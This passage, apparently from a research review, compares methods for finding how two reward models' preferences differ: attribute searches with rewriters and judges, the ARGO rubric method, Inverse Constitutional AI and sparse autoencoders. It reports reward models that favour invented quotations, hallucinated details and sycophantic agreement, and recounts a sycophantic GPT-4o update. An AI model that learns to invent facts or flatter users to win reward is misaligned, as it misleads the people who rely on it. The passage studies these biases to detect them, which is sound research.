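| Short quotation from a named official, with no citation | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Both |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Both |
| Encourages the user to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Both |
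| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Reward model only |
| Long bullets in a list of TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | Judge only |

The TikTok row is the best argument for using several rewriters. With GPT-5 mini alone, its effect of 6.37 would have been the largest in the study. The other two rewriters' edits barely changed the reward, so the 6.37 probably reflects something particular to GPT-5 mini's edits. Even for attributes whose effects appear with all the rewriters, the wording of the edit matters a lot, because the score changes from any two rewriters correlated at only about 0.5 across responses.

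The attribute about gathering evidence was confirmed even though only GPT-5 mini's edits both raised the reward model's score and were disfavoured by the judge. Haiku's edits also raised the score, and the judge also disfavoured Grok's. This can happen because Wang and colleagues test the reward model and the judge separately. One other confirmed attribute, describing the common mistakes that get people caught, has the same problem. Judging by the 95% intervals, the remaining eight show both effects with the same two rewriters.

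Some of the eight may also have broader explanations than their descriptions suggest. The paper prints three examples each for the advice about mental health and the description of common mistakes. In five of the six, the original response is a refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the edit adds a sentence, so the reward model may favour almost any addition to a bare refusal. Adding a harmless, unrelated sentence to the same refusals would help separate the two explanations.

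Some people would also disagree with the judge that recommending a mental health professional made the response worse. This disagreement matters less when the aim is to describe how two models differ, because the description can be accurate whichever model's preferences are better.

### How the search arrived at triple spaces

Wang and colleagues found the triple-space result the most surprising. It came from prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics. One of the sampled responses happened to contain a typing error, and the proposer suggested typing errors as an attribute. Four versions followed from there:

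| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Words separated by triple spaces | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model gave lower scores to responses with the first two attributes, so neither was a bias. A stricter search would have discarded both and never reached the third. They survived because each filter removes only a limited share of the candidates, even if more fail the definition, and because the judge strongly penalized errors, which put them near the Pareto frontier. None of the original responses had triple spaces, so reading them would not have suggested the attribute directly.

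The researchers then added triple spaces to responses on all 20 topics. The effect was clearly positive on 11 of them, with a high of 2.37 for conspiracy theories, and clearly negative on seven, with a low of −3.68 for workplace emails. The plain average of the 20 values is 0.07, so someone who pooled the topics would have concluded that spacing doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

Similarly, adding a list changed the score by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts and by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. Two reward models could therefore differ sharply on one kind of prompt but look the same on average, so a comparison should search for differences and report them by topic.

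### A description that is true but too narrow

The search found that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations from named officials or agencies on questions about events that never happened. In one example, a user asked whether an update to the game Elden Ring had secretly enabled play between consoles and PCs. The original response said it could not verify this. The edited version added an invented statement from the game's developer. Such an addition would usually lower the judge's score and raise the reward model's.

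Wang and colleagues suspected a more general tendency. Before seeing the test results, they wrote their own attribute for specific hallucinated details that were false but not obviously wrong. R(A) was 2.52 ± 0.51, about twice the effect of the quotation, and J(A) was 0.156. They speculate that rewards like this may be one reason language models become more convincing during training.

The search had found a real effect but described only a special case of it. Its scoring doesn't favour broader descriptions, since a narrow attribute can have as large an R(A) as a broad one. A person comparing two reward models should therefore test broader and narrower versions of each finding before reporting it, because the difference between "favours invented quotations" and "favours invented facts" would matter to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

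### Several rounds or one large batch?

A simpler search, which Wang and colleagues call best-of-N, writes all 320 candidates at once and keeps the best. They compared it with two searches that used the same total number of candidates, one with five rounds and four variations per survivor, the other with three rounds and eight variations.

They scored each search by adding up R(A) over the attributes that passed validation, with a penalty for repetition:

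score = sum of R(A) × (1 − similarity to the closest attribute with a higher R(A))

If one attribute has an R(A) of 2.0, and a near-copy with a similarity of 0.9 has an R(A) of 1.5, the copy adds only 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Without the similarity penalty, a search could score well by returning many rewordings of its best attribute.

Five rounds did best overall, three rounds came second and the single batch came last. However, each search ran only once per topic, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed. Wang and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more runs. The longer searches retest the surviving candidates on new prompts in every round, while the single batch picks its ten finalists after one test on 32 prompts. Part of the advantage may come from dropping candidates that passed by luck, which a single batch could also do with a second test. The triple-space example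 is better evidence that revision can find attributes that a first reading would miss, though it is only one example.

### A test with a known difference

Nobody has a complete list of Skywork's biases, so the main results can't show how many the search missed. To study this, Wang and colleagues built two reward models whose difference they knew. They took one reward model, r, and used it in both roles. For a response with a chosen attribute, such as a bulleted or numbered list, the scores became

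r₁ = r + b + noise

r₂ = r − b + noise

For a response without the attribute, both scores were r plus noise. If b is 0.5, a response with a list that originally scored 3.0 gets 3.5 from one model and 2.5 from the other, before noise is added. The noise represents all the other differences between two real reward models. The other two attributes were section headers and openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly". Simple pattern matching can detect all three, so detecting them didn't require a language model.

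The test covered only the first step, in which the proposer reads scored responses and suggests attributes. The proposer often suggested the right attribute even when b was very small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that it doesn't strictly limit its suggestions to attributes that separate high scores from low ones. A proposer that mentioned lists whenever some responses had them would pass the test without using the scores. The later steps would then have to identify which suggestions reflect a real difference.

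The attribute's frequency in the samples mattered much more. The proposer did best when many responses had the attribute and many did not, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each success rate comes from ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. For example, seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

### Replacing the judge with a second reward model

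A limited search in October 2026 found no published study that runs this procedure on two real reward models. The closest work explains reward models one at a time. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to read two responses and suggest why a particular reward model scored one higher. It tests each suggested attribute with two edits. Adding the attribute to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's. Suggestions that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a further round of DPO training, and suggestions that fail become the rejected ones.

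For one of the three reward models that He and colleagues studied, this training raised the share of suggestions that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. Across all three, the trained explainers reached 38% to 48%, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. If edits moved the scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass both tests, so the explanations contain real information, but more than half still fail. He and colleagues did not compare the three reward models with one another. Their two-way test could also be used in such a comparison, to guard against attributes that seem to matter only because the edit added text.

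*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures chosen biases in five reward models, including the Skywork model above, but doesn't generate hypotheses from their disagreements. Kempf and colleagues describe how two versions of a language model differ, starting from what each version writes.

To adapt the search of Wang and colleagues, a researcher would first need to measure both models in the same way. The original definition uses the average score change for the reward model and a win rate for the judge, and these can favor opposite responses even when both are calculated from the same model. Suppose adding a list raises a response's score by 3 in four pairs and lowers it by 1 in six. The average change is (12 − 6) / 10 = 0.6, but the version with the list wins only 40% of the time. Under the original definition, this would count as a disagreement even if the same model served as both reward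 model and judge.

Win rates for both models would avoid this, and they don't depend on the size of either model's scores. But they ignore how much an attribute matters. A better measure is the average change in score, after dividing each model's changes by the standard deviation of its score gaps between ordinary responses to the same prompts. Call the changes Δ_A and Δ_B and the standard deviations s_A and s_B. The difference between the models on an attribute is then

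D = average of (Δ_A / s_A − Δ_B / s_B)

Suppose the standard deviations s_A and s_B are 4 and 0.5, and adding a list raises A's score by 1.0 and B's by 0.25. In standard deviations, the changes are 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B, so D is −0.25. B therefore favours lists more, even though A's raw score rises more.

D also addresses the problem in the row about gathering evidence. Both reward models score the same edits, and D subtracts within each pair before averaging, so the two effects can't come from different rewriters. If a rewriter's clumsy phrasing lowers both models' scores by the same number of standard deviations, its effect cancels out.

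### Disagreement without opposite tastes

The original definition counts only attributes that one model favours and the other marks down. This makes sense for finding faults, but it could miss most of what separates two versions of a reward model. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language-model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, overall and on 87 attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still gave the same answer on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons (excluding two judges heavily influenced by response order). In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

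Cao and colleagues argue that such judges differ in how much weight they give each attribute, and reward models could easily differ in the same way. Suppose A gives a response 2 points for being specific and 1 for being insightful, while B gives 1 point and 2 points. Given a specific plan and an insightful one, A scores the specific plan higher by 1 and B scores the insightful plan higher by 1. Yet making any response more specific or more insightful raises both models' scores, so a search for attributes with opposite effects would find nothing, even though the models disagree on every pair of this kind. If the two models' scales are equal, D is +1 for specificity and −1 for insight.

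The adapted search should therefore look for large values of D and report each model's effect alongside it. A D of 0.5 could mean that both models reward the attribute and A rewards it more, or that A rewards it and B penalises it. A developer would probably react differently to these two cases.

The evidence from judges is weaker for factual accuracy, the correctness of the final answer and the quality of the strategy, where agreement fell to between 64% and 68%. Judges that disagreed overall often disagreed about how the responses compared on these attributes. Reward models may also differ in this way, for instance if only one of them can recognise a wrong answer. An edit that introduces an error would then lower only one model's score, just as it might if the models valued accuracy differently.

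### Finding responses on which the two models differ

The original search gives the proposer only the reward model's scores and uses the judge's choices later, as a filter. The first hypotheses therefore describe what the reward model favours, whether or not the judge agrees. This works fairly well when the second model is a judge with different standards, but two versions of one reward model will share most of their preferences, so many of these hypotheses would describe what the two have in common.

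Both models should instead score the samples before the proposer reads them. A simple way to do this is to draw 16 responses to each prompt and find the one that each model scores highest. If these differ, they form a pair on which the models disagree. The proposer reads a batch of these pairs, with A's top-scoring response on one side and B's on the other, and suggests what A's have in common that B's do not. Such pairs should be common, since even the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on identical preference data often scored different responses highest.

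Many of these pairs will be near-ties. Setting a minimum gap, such as half a standard deviation for each model, leaves fewer pairs but a clearer pattern. The search looks for attributes that one named model favours more, so the researcher should run it once for each model. The researcher should also drop the reversed scores and the final removal of harmless attributes, because they steer the search towards faults, and a difference between versions may be an improvement.

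Choosing pairs by disagreement doesn't seem to make them much harder to describe. Cao and colleagues selected the 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges with a clear verdict sided with the minority. Agreement on the winner fell from 74.0% on the full collection to 49.8% on these pairs, but agreement on individual attributes fell only from 88.2% to 84.3%. So a single verifier can probably describe most such pairs in terms that other models would accept.

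The selected pairs are suitable only for generating hypotheses. If two models disagree on 20% of pairs, and one attribute accounts for half of those disagreements, that attribute affects 10% of all pairs. Measuring its importance on the disagreement set alone would make it look five times as common, so D should come from a separate, ordinary sample of prompts. The adaptation is also cheaper, because calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the main expense of the original search and a second reward model of ordinary size costs much less to run. The savings could pay for more topics.

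### Attributes that the samples lack

A proposer rarely suggests an attribute that none of the responses has. Revision can partly overcome this limit, as it did with triple spaces, and five of the 17 final candidates had appeared in 0.0% of the original responses. But even triple spaces began with a typing error in one sample, and the search would have had no obvious way to find that attribute if all the sampled responses had been cleanly typed.

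What a comparison of two reward models can find therefore depends largely on which models write the responses. Suppose the newer reward model strongly favours responses that claim to have run a web search. If none of the sampled responses make this claim, the two reward models will appear to agree. The six open models in the original study were mostly small and wrote many short refusals, so their responses may not represent what a stronger policy would write.

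The most relevant samples come from the policies that the reward models will train. A developer who has already trained a policy against each version can add both sets of responses, which will contain attributes that one reward model has made more common. Before any training, a developer can roughly approximate these responses by best-of-n sampling with each reward model, although this can only select from responses that the starting model already produces. Handwritten attributes can cover some of what the samples miss, as they did with hallucinated details, and the rewriter can test them even if no sample has them.

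## Can two reward models be compared by turning each into a written rubric?

The search by Wang and colleagues tests attributes one at a time. Another approach is to write a reward model's preferences as a rubric, a set of grading criteria for a judge to follow. If the judge picks the same responses as the reward model, the rubric is a reasonable description of what the reward model favours. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), a method from OpenAI. The paper compares the rubrics ARGO produced for two reward models, each trained on the preferences of a different group of people.

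### Matching a judge to a reward model

The judge is a reasoning model that stays the same throughout, so only the rubric in its prompt changes. For each pair of responses, the reward model's scores give a probability p that y₁ is better than y₂. The judge, working from the rubric, gives its own probability q. ARGO looks for the rubric with the smallest average KL divergence between the two. With only two possible outcomes, the divergence for one pair is

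KL(p, q) = p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The divergence is 0 when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. Suppose the reward model scores y₁ about 1.4 higher than y₂, so that p = 0.80. If the judge's q is 0.60, the divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 = 0.091. The table gives the divergence for four judges.

| Judge's probability q | KL divergence | Same choice as the reward model? |
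|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | Yes |

The judge that gives the reward model's preferred response a probability of 0.99 does worse than the one that gives it 0.40, because the reward model's own probability was only 0.80. ARGO therefore favours rubrics that produce probabilities near 0.5 where the reward model's scores are close. The accuracy figures that Sodhi and colleagues report only count how often the judge and the reward model choose the same response, so they would rank the judge at 0.99 above the one at 0.40.

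### Training the rubric writer

A second language model writes the rubrics. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The writer produces a batch of candidate rubrics. Its instructions allow any criteria relevant to the task, and a typical rubric has a list of criteria, a description of each and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each candidate to a set of training pairs. ARGO combines the judge's agreement with the reward model on these pairs into one score for the rubric.
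3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. ARGO rewrites the writer's prompt to include feedback on which attempts worked and which did not.

Wang and colleagues also put the history of earlier attempts into a prompt, but they didn't change the model that wrote the attributes. ARGO changes both the writing model and its prompt, and Sodhi and colleagues saw gains from each change. They tracked the 50 best rubrics at each stage of training. For both reward models, the average and maximum agreement on held-out pairs went up.

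### General users and policy experts

Population A resembles the general public that uses ChatGPT, and Population B consists of experts who know OpenAI's policies better. Each population had its own dataset of prompts, response pairs and preferences, and its own reward model. ARGO learned a rubric for each reward model from that population's pairs. The table lists the criteria in one of the top-scoring rubrics for each model, in their original order.

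| | General users (A) | Policy experts (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevance and directness | The exact answer requested, with few extras |
| 2 | Concrete deliverables and examples | Factual and technical accuracy |
| 3 | Helpfulness, including unrequested suggestions | Following instructions and formats |
| 4 | Accuracy and sound reasoning | Natural, fluent writing |
| 5 | Tone that matches the user's | Safety and ethics |
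| 6 | Clarity and structure | Memory of the user's preferences |
| 7 | Variety and creativity | |
| 8 | Following instructions and formats | |

Both rubrics also list biases. According to A's list, the reward model prefers code blocks and lists, a confident tone, and answers that accept the user's premise. It may penalise a refusal to guess when the user has hinted that speculation is welcome. B's list includes penalties for invented details, long menus of options, and claims of actions the assistant never took, such as sending an email. It also includes preferences for refusals under 60 words and for asking one targeted question instead of guessing.

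The two rubrics conflict most clearly on unrequested help. A's rubric rewards suggestions the user didn't ask for, while B's penalises extra tips that get in the way of the main answer. But they also overlap a lot. Both penalise long answers where a direct one would do and reward responses that keep to a requested format.

The order of the criteria may not match their order of importance. The excerpts give no weights, and an earlier rubric for B listed instruction following second with a weight of 15% and accuracy third with 20%. The comment on concrete deliverables in A's rubric, "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies," is stronger evidence than the order that A's reward model puts usefulness above accuracy.

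Sodhi and colleagues infer from this line that training against A's reward model could increase hallucination. The policy might learn to confidently produce exactly what the user requested, with errors that only a careful reader would notice. They also infer mild sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) from the preference for accepting premises and affirming the user's view.

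OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a known case of this problem. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

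This makes the inference plausible, but neither account connects A's reward model to the signal in that update. Sodhi and colleagues also don't report training a policy against either reward model to see whether the policy became more sycophantic. And accepting the user's premise is right when the premise is true. A more direct test would compare the reward model's scores for responses that accept a false premise and responses that correct it.

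### What the accuracy figures measure

For population A, Sodhi and colleagues also trained rubrics directly on the users' original choices. These rubrics ended training with a held-out accuracy of about 64%, compared with about 76% for the rubrics trained on the reward model's labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices, which gives the rubrics a cleaner training target.

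The explanation is reasonable, but the size of the gap depends on what each rubric was scored against. Sodhi and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the 64% rubrics against the reward model or the users' choices, though elsewhere in the post accuracy means agreement with the reward model.

The choice of test labels could change a rubric's score a great deal. Suppose the users' choices match the reward model's on 70% of pairs, and the mismatches are random. A rubric that matches the reward model on 76% of pairs would then match the users on only 0.76 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.30 = 60% of them. If both kinds of rubric were scored against the reward model, the ones trained on its labels had an advantage, because they were trained and tested on the same target.

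A rubric with 76% accuracy may also be too inaccurate to show how two reward models differ. In the earlier example, two reward models disagreed on 200 of 1,000 pairs. A rubric with 76% accuracy gets 240 of the 1,000 wrong, and those errors could include all 200 pairs where the models disagree. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often their two reward models agree.

### How B's rubrics grew simpler

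Agreement with B's reward model rose sharply twice during training, and Sodhi and colleagues use these jumps to divide the run into three periods.

In the first 200 steps, the rubrics relied on "gates", rules that capped a response's score if it broke them. For example, a response with invented references could score no more than 3 overall. Other rules penalized false claims about what the assistant had just done, with different penalties for explicit and implied claims.

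From step 200 to step 599, the rubrics gave each criterion a percentage weight, with 30% for fulfilling the task and 5% for safety. They also included instructions for adjusting the weights for creative writing or sensitive topics. After step 600, most of the gates and weights disappeared. The rubric in the table above comes from this last period and mostly leaves the judge to decide how to combine the criteria.

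Sodhi and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to the simpler scoring, because a judge can easily misapply gates and caps. This seems likely, but the simpler scoring also makes the rubric less useful as a description. Gates and weights specify how to trade one criterion against another. Without them, the judge makes these trade-offs itself, so they no longer appear in the text. The most accurate rubric may therefore be less informative than an earlier one about how much accuracy B's reward model would give up for a more natural style.

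Because the rubric and the judge share the work, it is also hard to know which lines in a rubric matter. ARGO scores the rubric as a whole, so a line could be useless, or even wrong, without lowering the score by much. For example, B's final rubric includes an instruction to match the user's language, but its list of biases allows a mismatch if the writing is fluent.

One remedy is to delete each criterion in turn and measure how much accuracy falls. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a rubric learned from preference pairs. Removing the criterion on clarity and structure lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, and removing the one on compliance with requirements lowered it by 3.7. Sodhi and colleagues report no such test for the lines they base their inferences on.

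### Do different rubrics mean different preferences?

Even if every line matters, two rubrics can differ when the reward models' preferences do not. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics reflect differences in the prompts and responses as well as in the populations' preferences. For example, safety is one of B's six criteria but is not among A's eight. A's reward model may give safety less weight, or A's pairs may have included few dangerous requests, so that a safety criterion would hardly have improved the judge's agreement. In Movva and colleagues' terms, a preference about safety might not have been measurable in A's data.

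The rubrics could also differ by chance. Xie and colleagues ran their method five times with different random seeds, each time on a different sample from one human-labeled dataset, HelpSteer3. Every run produced a different rubric, but the judges that used them were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation below 0.45 percentage points on each of four benchmarks. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, obtained two lists of principles from one dataset. The lists had little in common but reached 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy.

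Rubrics for individual coding tasks raise the same concern. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) treat raw scores as comparable only between solutions graded with the same rubric, because rubrics generated independently may cover different requirements. None of these studies used ARGO, whose reinforcement learning might produce more consistent rubrics. But they suggest it is risky to assume that a difference between two single rubrics reflects a difference between two reward models.

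Three controls would help separate these explanations: repeating the runs, using the same pairs for both reward models, and testing each rubric on the other model. Sodhi and colleagues don't report any of them.

Repeated runs show how much the rubric changes when the reward model stays the same. A researcher could run ARGO five times on each reward model, starting from a fresh copy of the writer each time, and count how many rubrics tolerate minor inaccuracies. If all five of A's do and none of B's do, chance is an unlikely explanation, since the probability that five such rubrics out of ten would all be A's by luck is 1 in 252. If three of A's and one of B's do, the difference could easily be chance. The 50 best rubrics from a single run can't replace repeated runs, because they come from the same writer and may all share its tendencies.

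It would also help to run ARGO on two reward models trained on the same preference data with different random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models often rank different responses first. Any difference between their rubrics can't come from the labelers, so it gives a baseline for comparing A with B.

**Shared pairs** remove the differences in prompts and responses, and they need no new human labels because a reward model can score any pair. Sodhi and colleagues ran A's reward model on A's pairs and B's on B's pairs. Each reward model could also be run on the other's pairs, giving four rubrics. If a safety criterion appears in both rubrics learned from B's pairs, the pairs explain it, and if it appears in both rubrics learned from B's reward model, the reward model explains it.

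Even this would only show that the reward models differ, not that the people do. If population A never had to choose between a refusal and a dangerous answer, its reward model could not learn which they would have chosen, and its scores for such pairs may be close to arbitrary. The difference still matters to a developer who plans to train a policy with that reward model, but reporting it as a preference of ChatGPT's users would be a mistake.

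**Testing A's rubric on B's reward model** shows whether a difference in wording leads to a difference in choices. Return to the 1,000 pairs on which two reward models agree 80% of the time, and give a judge the rubric learned from A. Suppose its choices match the reward models' as follows:

| | Matches A | Matches B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 pairs where A and B agree | 630 | 630 |
| 200 pairs where they disagree | 130 | 70 |
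| All 1,000 pairs | 760 | 700 |

As with benchmark accuracy, the whole gap between the two totals comes from the disagreement set. If d is the share of pairs on which A and B disagree, and k is the share of those on which the judge sides with A, then

accuracy on A − accuracy on B = d × (2k − 1)

In the example, this is 0.20 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. If the gap were zero, k would be one half, and A's rubric would predict B's choices as well as it predicts A's. The rubric would then contain no useful information about how A and B differ, however distinctive it seemed.

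The judge's own preferences might have led it to agree with A on 130 of the 200 pairs even without a rubric, so a researcher should repeat the test without the rubric and look at the change in k. A result from Xie and colleagues gives an idea of how much the judge can contribute. On RewardBench 2, a small Qwen model reached 74.4% accuracy without a rubric and 80.9% with one. A separate problem for this test is that a rubric's meaning can depend on the judge.

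Xie and colleagues come close to a cross-test in another experiment. They learned one rubric from human preferences and another from GPT-4's preferences, and used both on the same benchmarks. With the small Qwen model as the judge, average accuracy was 84.6% for the human rubric and 84.4% for the GPT-4 one. However, two judges that are each right on 84% of pairs could still disagree on as many as 32% of them.

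A more direct approach would be to change ARGO's target so that the writer learns a single rubric for the disagreement set, rather than one for each reward model. The rubric would be scored by how well the judge predicts which response A chose and which B chose, so it would get no credit for describing preferences that A and B share. This approach would still need repeated runs, and it would need a minimum score gap to exclude near-ties.

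### Web pages, and one rubric for everything

Sodhi and colleagues also ran ARGO on a reward model for the visual design of web pages, trained on human raters' comparisons of how pages looked. The rubric gave the most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to usability and reliability. In one example, the reward model scored a page with a stronger layout higher even though some of its buttons were broken. Sodhi and colleagues conclude that a developer would need a second reward model or test for functionality.

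The finding about broken buttons is useful, and a developer could easily check it by breaking the buttons on one copy of a page and scoring both copies. The weight on content quality is harder to explain, because the two pages in each pair had the same content and differed only in presentation. If the content really was identical, a preference about it could not have affected the reward model's choices. The criterion may refer to how the page presents its content, or it may have no effect on the rubric's judgments.

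ARGO learns one rubric per domain, and its domain for ordinary chat includes both poems and programming. Sodhi and colleagues note that one rubric can be too coarse when preferences vary within a domain, as they might between sales reports and legal documents. A single rubric also tends to leave out preferences that affect few prompts. Suppose legal questions make up 5% of the pairs, and a criterion about citing statutes would correct the judge on a tenth of those. Adding it would raise overall agreement by only half a percentage point, which training noise could easily hide.

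Two reward models that differ mainly on legal questions could therefore have very similar rubrics. Sodhi and colleagues suggest combining shared criteria with prompt-specific ones. Until someone builds such a system, a researcher can run ARGO separately on each subject, though each subject requires a full training run.

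## What do automatically discovered attributes show about how preference datasets differ?

ARGO's rubrics for the two populations describe reward models, and a reward model can differ from the people whose choices trained it. Two other methods look for attributes directly in the preference pairs and labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to explain individual choices and keeps the explanations that also predict other choices. Movva and colleagues first identify how paired responses differ, then check which differences predict the labels. Both methods usually describe one dataset at a time, so comparing datasets requires matching descriptions from separate searches.

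### From choices to a constitution

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model chooses between responses by following a written list of principles, the constitution. Findeis and colleagues reverse this. They start with the choices, p_o, and look for the constitution c with the highest

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), where c has at most n principles

p_M(c) denotes the choices a judge M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the annotators choose the same response. Most of the experiments allow five principles.

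The search has five steps:

1. A language model sees one preference pair and the annotator's choice, and proposes short principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The method converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar principles into clusters.
3. It draws one principle at random from each cluster and drops the others as duplicates.
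4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and answers that it favours the first response, favours the second, or doesn't apply.
5. The method drops principles that don't help to predict the choices and those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the top n.

The first step uses two prompts, one of which tells the model that the annotators were looking for bad responses. Without that prompt, the model rarely suggested unflattering principles. Several of these principles fit real data. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs, the constitution included a principle that favoured wordy or redundant responses. Few annotators would have given this as their reason for choosing a response.

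The testing and filtering steps contribute the most. Findeis and colleagues swapped every label in AlpacaEval, so that the response people disliked counted as the chosen one. With a constitution learned from 65 of these pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. When they picked principles at random from the clusters instead of testing them, it matched 41%.

Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the swapped labels, so the constitution clearly gave it information about them. On the original labels, it matched 73% without a constitution and 68% with one. Agreement is therefore a good test of a constitution only when the judge would choose differently without it. This is a problem for comparing two ordinary preference datasets, because both may be close to the judge's default preferences, and then a poor constitution can score almost as well as a good one.

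Findeis and colleagues also warn that quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well, as Clifford and colleagues later found in practice.

### Testing a constitution on other people's choices

If two groups have different preferences, a constitution learned from one group should predict that group's choices better than the other group's. Findeis and colleagues first tested this on two visitors to LMArena, one of whom had labeled 12 pairs and the other 9. Each visitor's constitution matched more than 90% of their own choices and about 80% of the other's. But the judge already did well without a constitution, so the gain, averaged over six runs, was only about one pair for the first visitor and half a pair for the second.

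A larger experiment used PRISM. Earlier work had found that annotators born in one region (group A) ranked Mistral-7b unusually high and those born in another (group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which group A had preferred Mistral and 80 in which group B had rejected Llama, and learned constitutions from each set. The table shows how often the judge agreed with each group's choices.

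| | Group A's choices | Group B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| With group A's constitution | 77% | 38% |
| With group B's constitution | 50% | 61% |
| With no constitution | 58% | 57% |

Group A's constitutions consistently favoured concise responses. Group B's varied more but often favoured detailed ones. This difference seems to be most of what the constitutions captured, because reversing the choices based on A's constitution would match about 62% of B's choices, as many as B's own constitution does.

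The experiment had no held-out data because the samples were so small. The choice of pairs is a bigger concern. Mistral wrote the chosen response in all of group A's pairs, so any description of Mistral's style would predict these choices. If Mistral tends to write short answers, the search would find a preference for concision even if group A had no such preference. Findeis and colleagues could have checked this by learning a constitution from pairs in which other annotators chose Mistral. If that constitution also favoured concision, the principle would describe Mistral rather than group A.

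A better-controlled test used HH-RLHF, which has separate collections for helpfulness and harmlessness. Constitutions were learned from 100 pairs of each and tested on 1,000 new pairs. They improved the judge's agreement on the collection they came from but transferred poorly to the other. Every harmlessness constitution included a principle against promoting illegal acts, while the helpfulness ones often concerned tone and engagement. The two sets of annotators had different goals, so a difference was expected, and the result shows that the method can find a known difference.

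Another option is to discover principles in a pooled sample and then apply them to each dataset. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 PRISM and LMArena pairs, picked out those that suggested a bias, and tested them on the wider datasets. A principle that favours neutrality over information matched 58% of the choices it applied to in PRISM but only 41% in LMArena. Because one model applied the same wording to both datasets, the figures can be compared without deciding whether two differently worded principles mean the same thing.

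### Features of the difference between two responses

Inverse Constitutional AI needs to know which response won before it can suggest anything. Movva and colleagues leave the labels until last. They first convert each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one from the other:

e_Δ = e(y₁) − e(y₂)

Responses with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the difference between the embeddings of y₁ and y₂ contains information about how the two responses differ. But the individual numbers in that difference have no meaning a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses them as a short list of features that, ideally, a person can interpret.

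The autoencoder's encoder turns e_Δ into 32 feature values, about four of which are nonzero, and its decoder produces an approximation of e_Δ from those values alone. Training adjusts both parts to make the approximation as close as possible to e_Δ. Because only a few features can be nonzero for any pair, the approximation is generally closest when each feature represents a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response using a list where the other uses paragraphs.

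The limit of four features per pair is an average over the batch. A batch of 100 pairs produces 3,200 feature values, and training keeps the 400 largest and sets the rest to zero. A pair of very different responses might keep seven values, while a pair of near-copies might keep only one. Values can be negative, which most sparse autoencoders don't allow. A positive value for the list feature would mean y₁ has more of a list, and a negative value would mean y₂ does.

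Thirty-two features is very few compared with the roughly 65,000 in the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used to compare language models. Movva and colleagues found that adding features didn't improve predictions of the labels and produced more near-duplicates. But the number of features does affect how detailed the description is. On Community Alignment, they counted 24 distinct, well-described features with a 32-feature autoencoder and 72 with a 128-feature one. A short list of attributes therefore doesn't show that the responses in a dataset differ in only a few ways.

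*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a reward model, and *SparseRM* (2025) applies one to a language model's internal layers. The features in both papers describe how the model represents a text, while the features Movva and colleagues find describe how paired responses differ.

### Naming the features and measuring their effects

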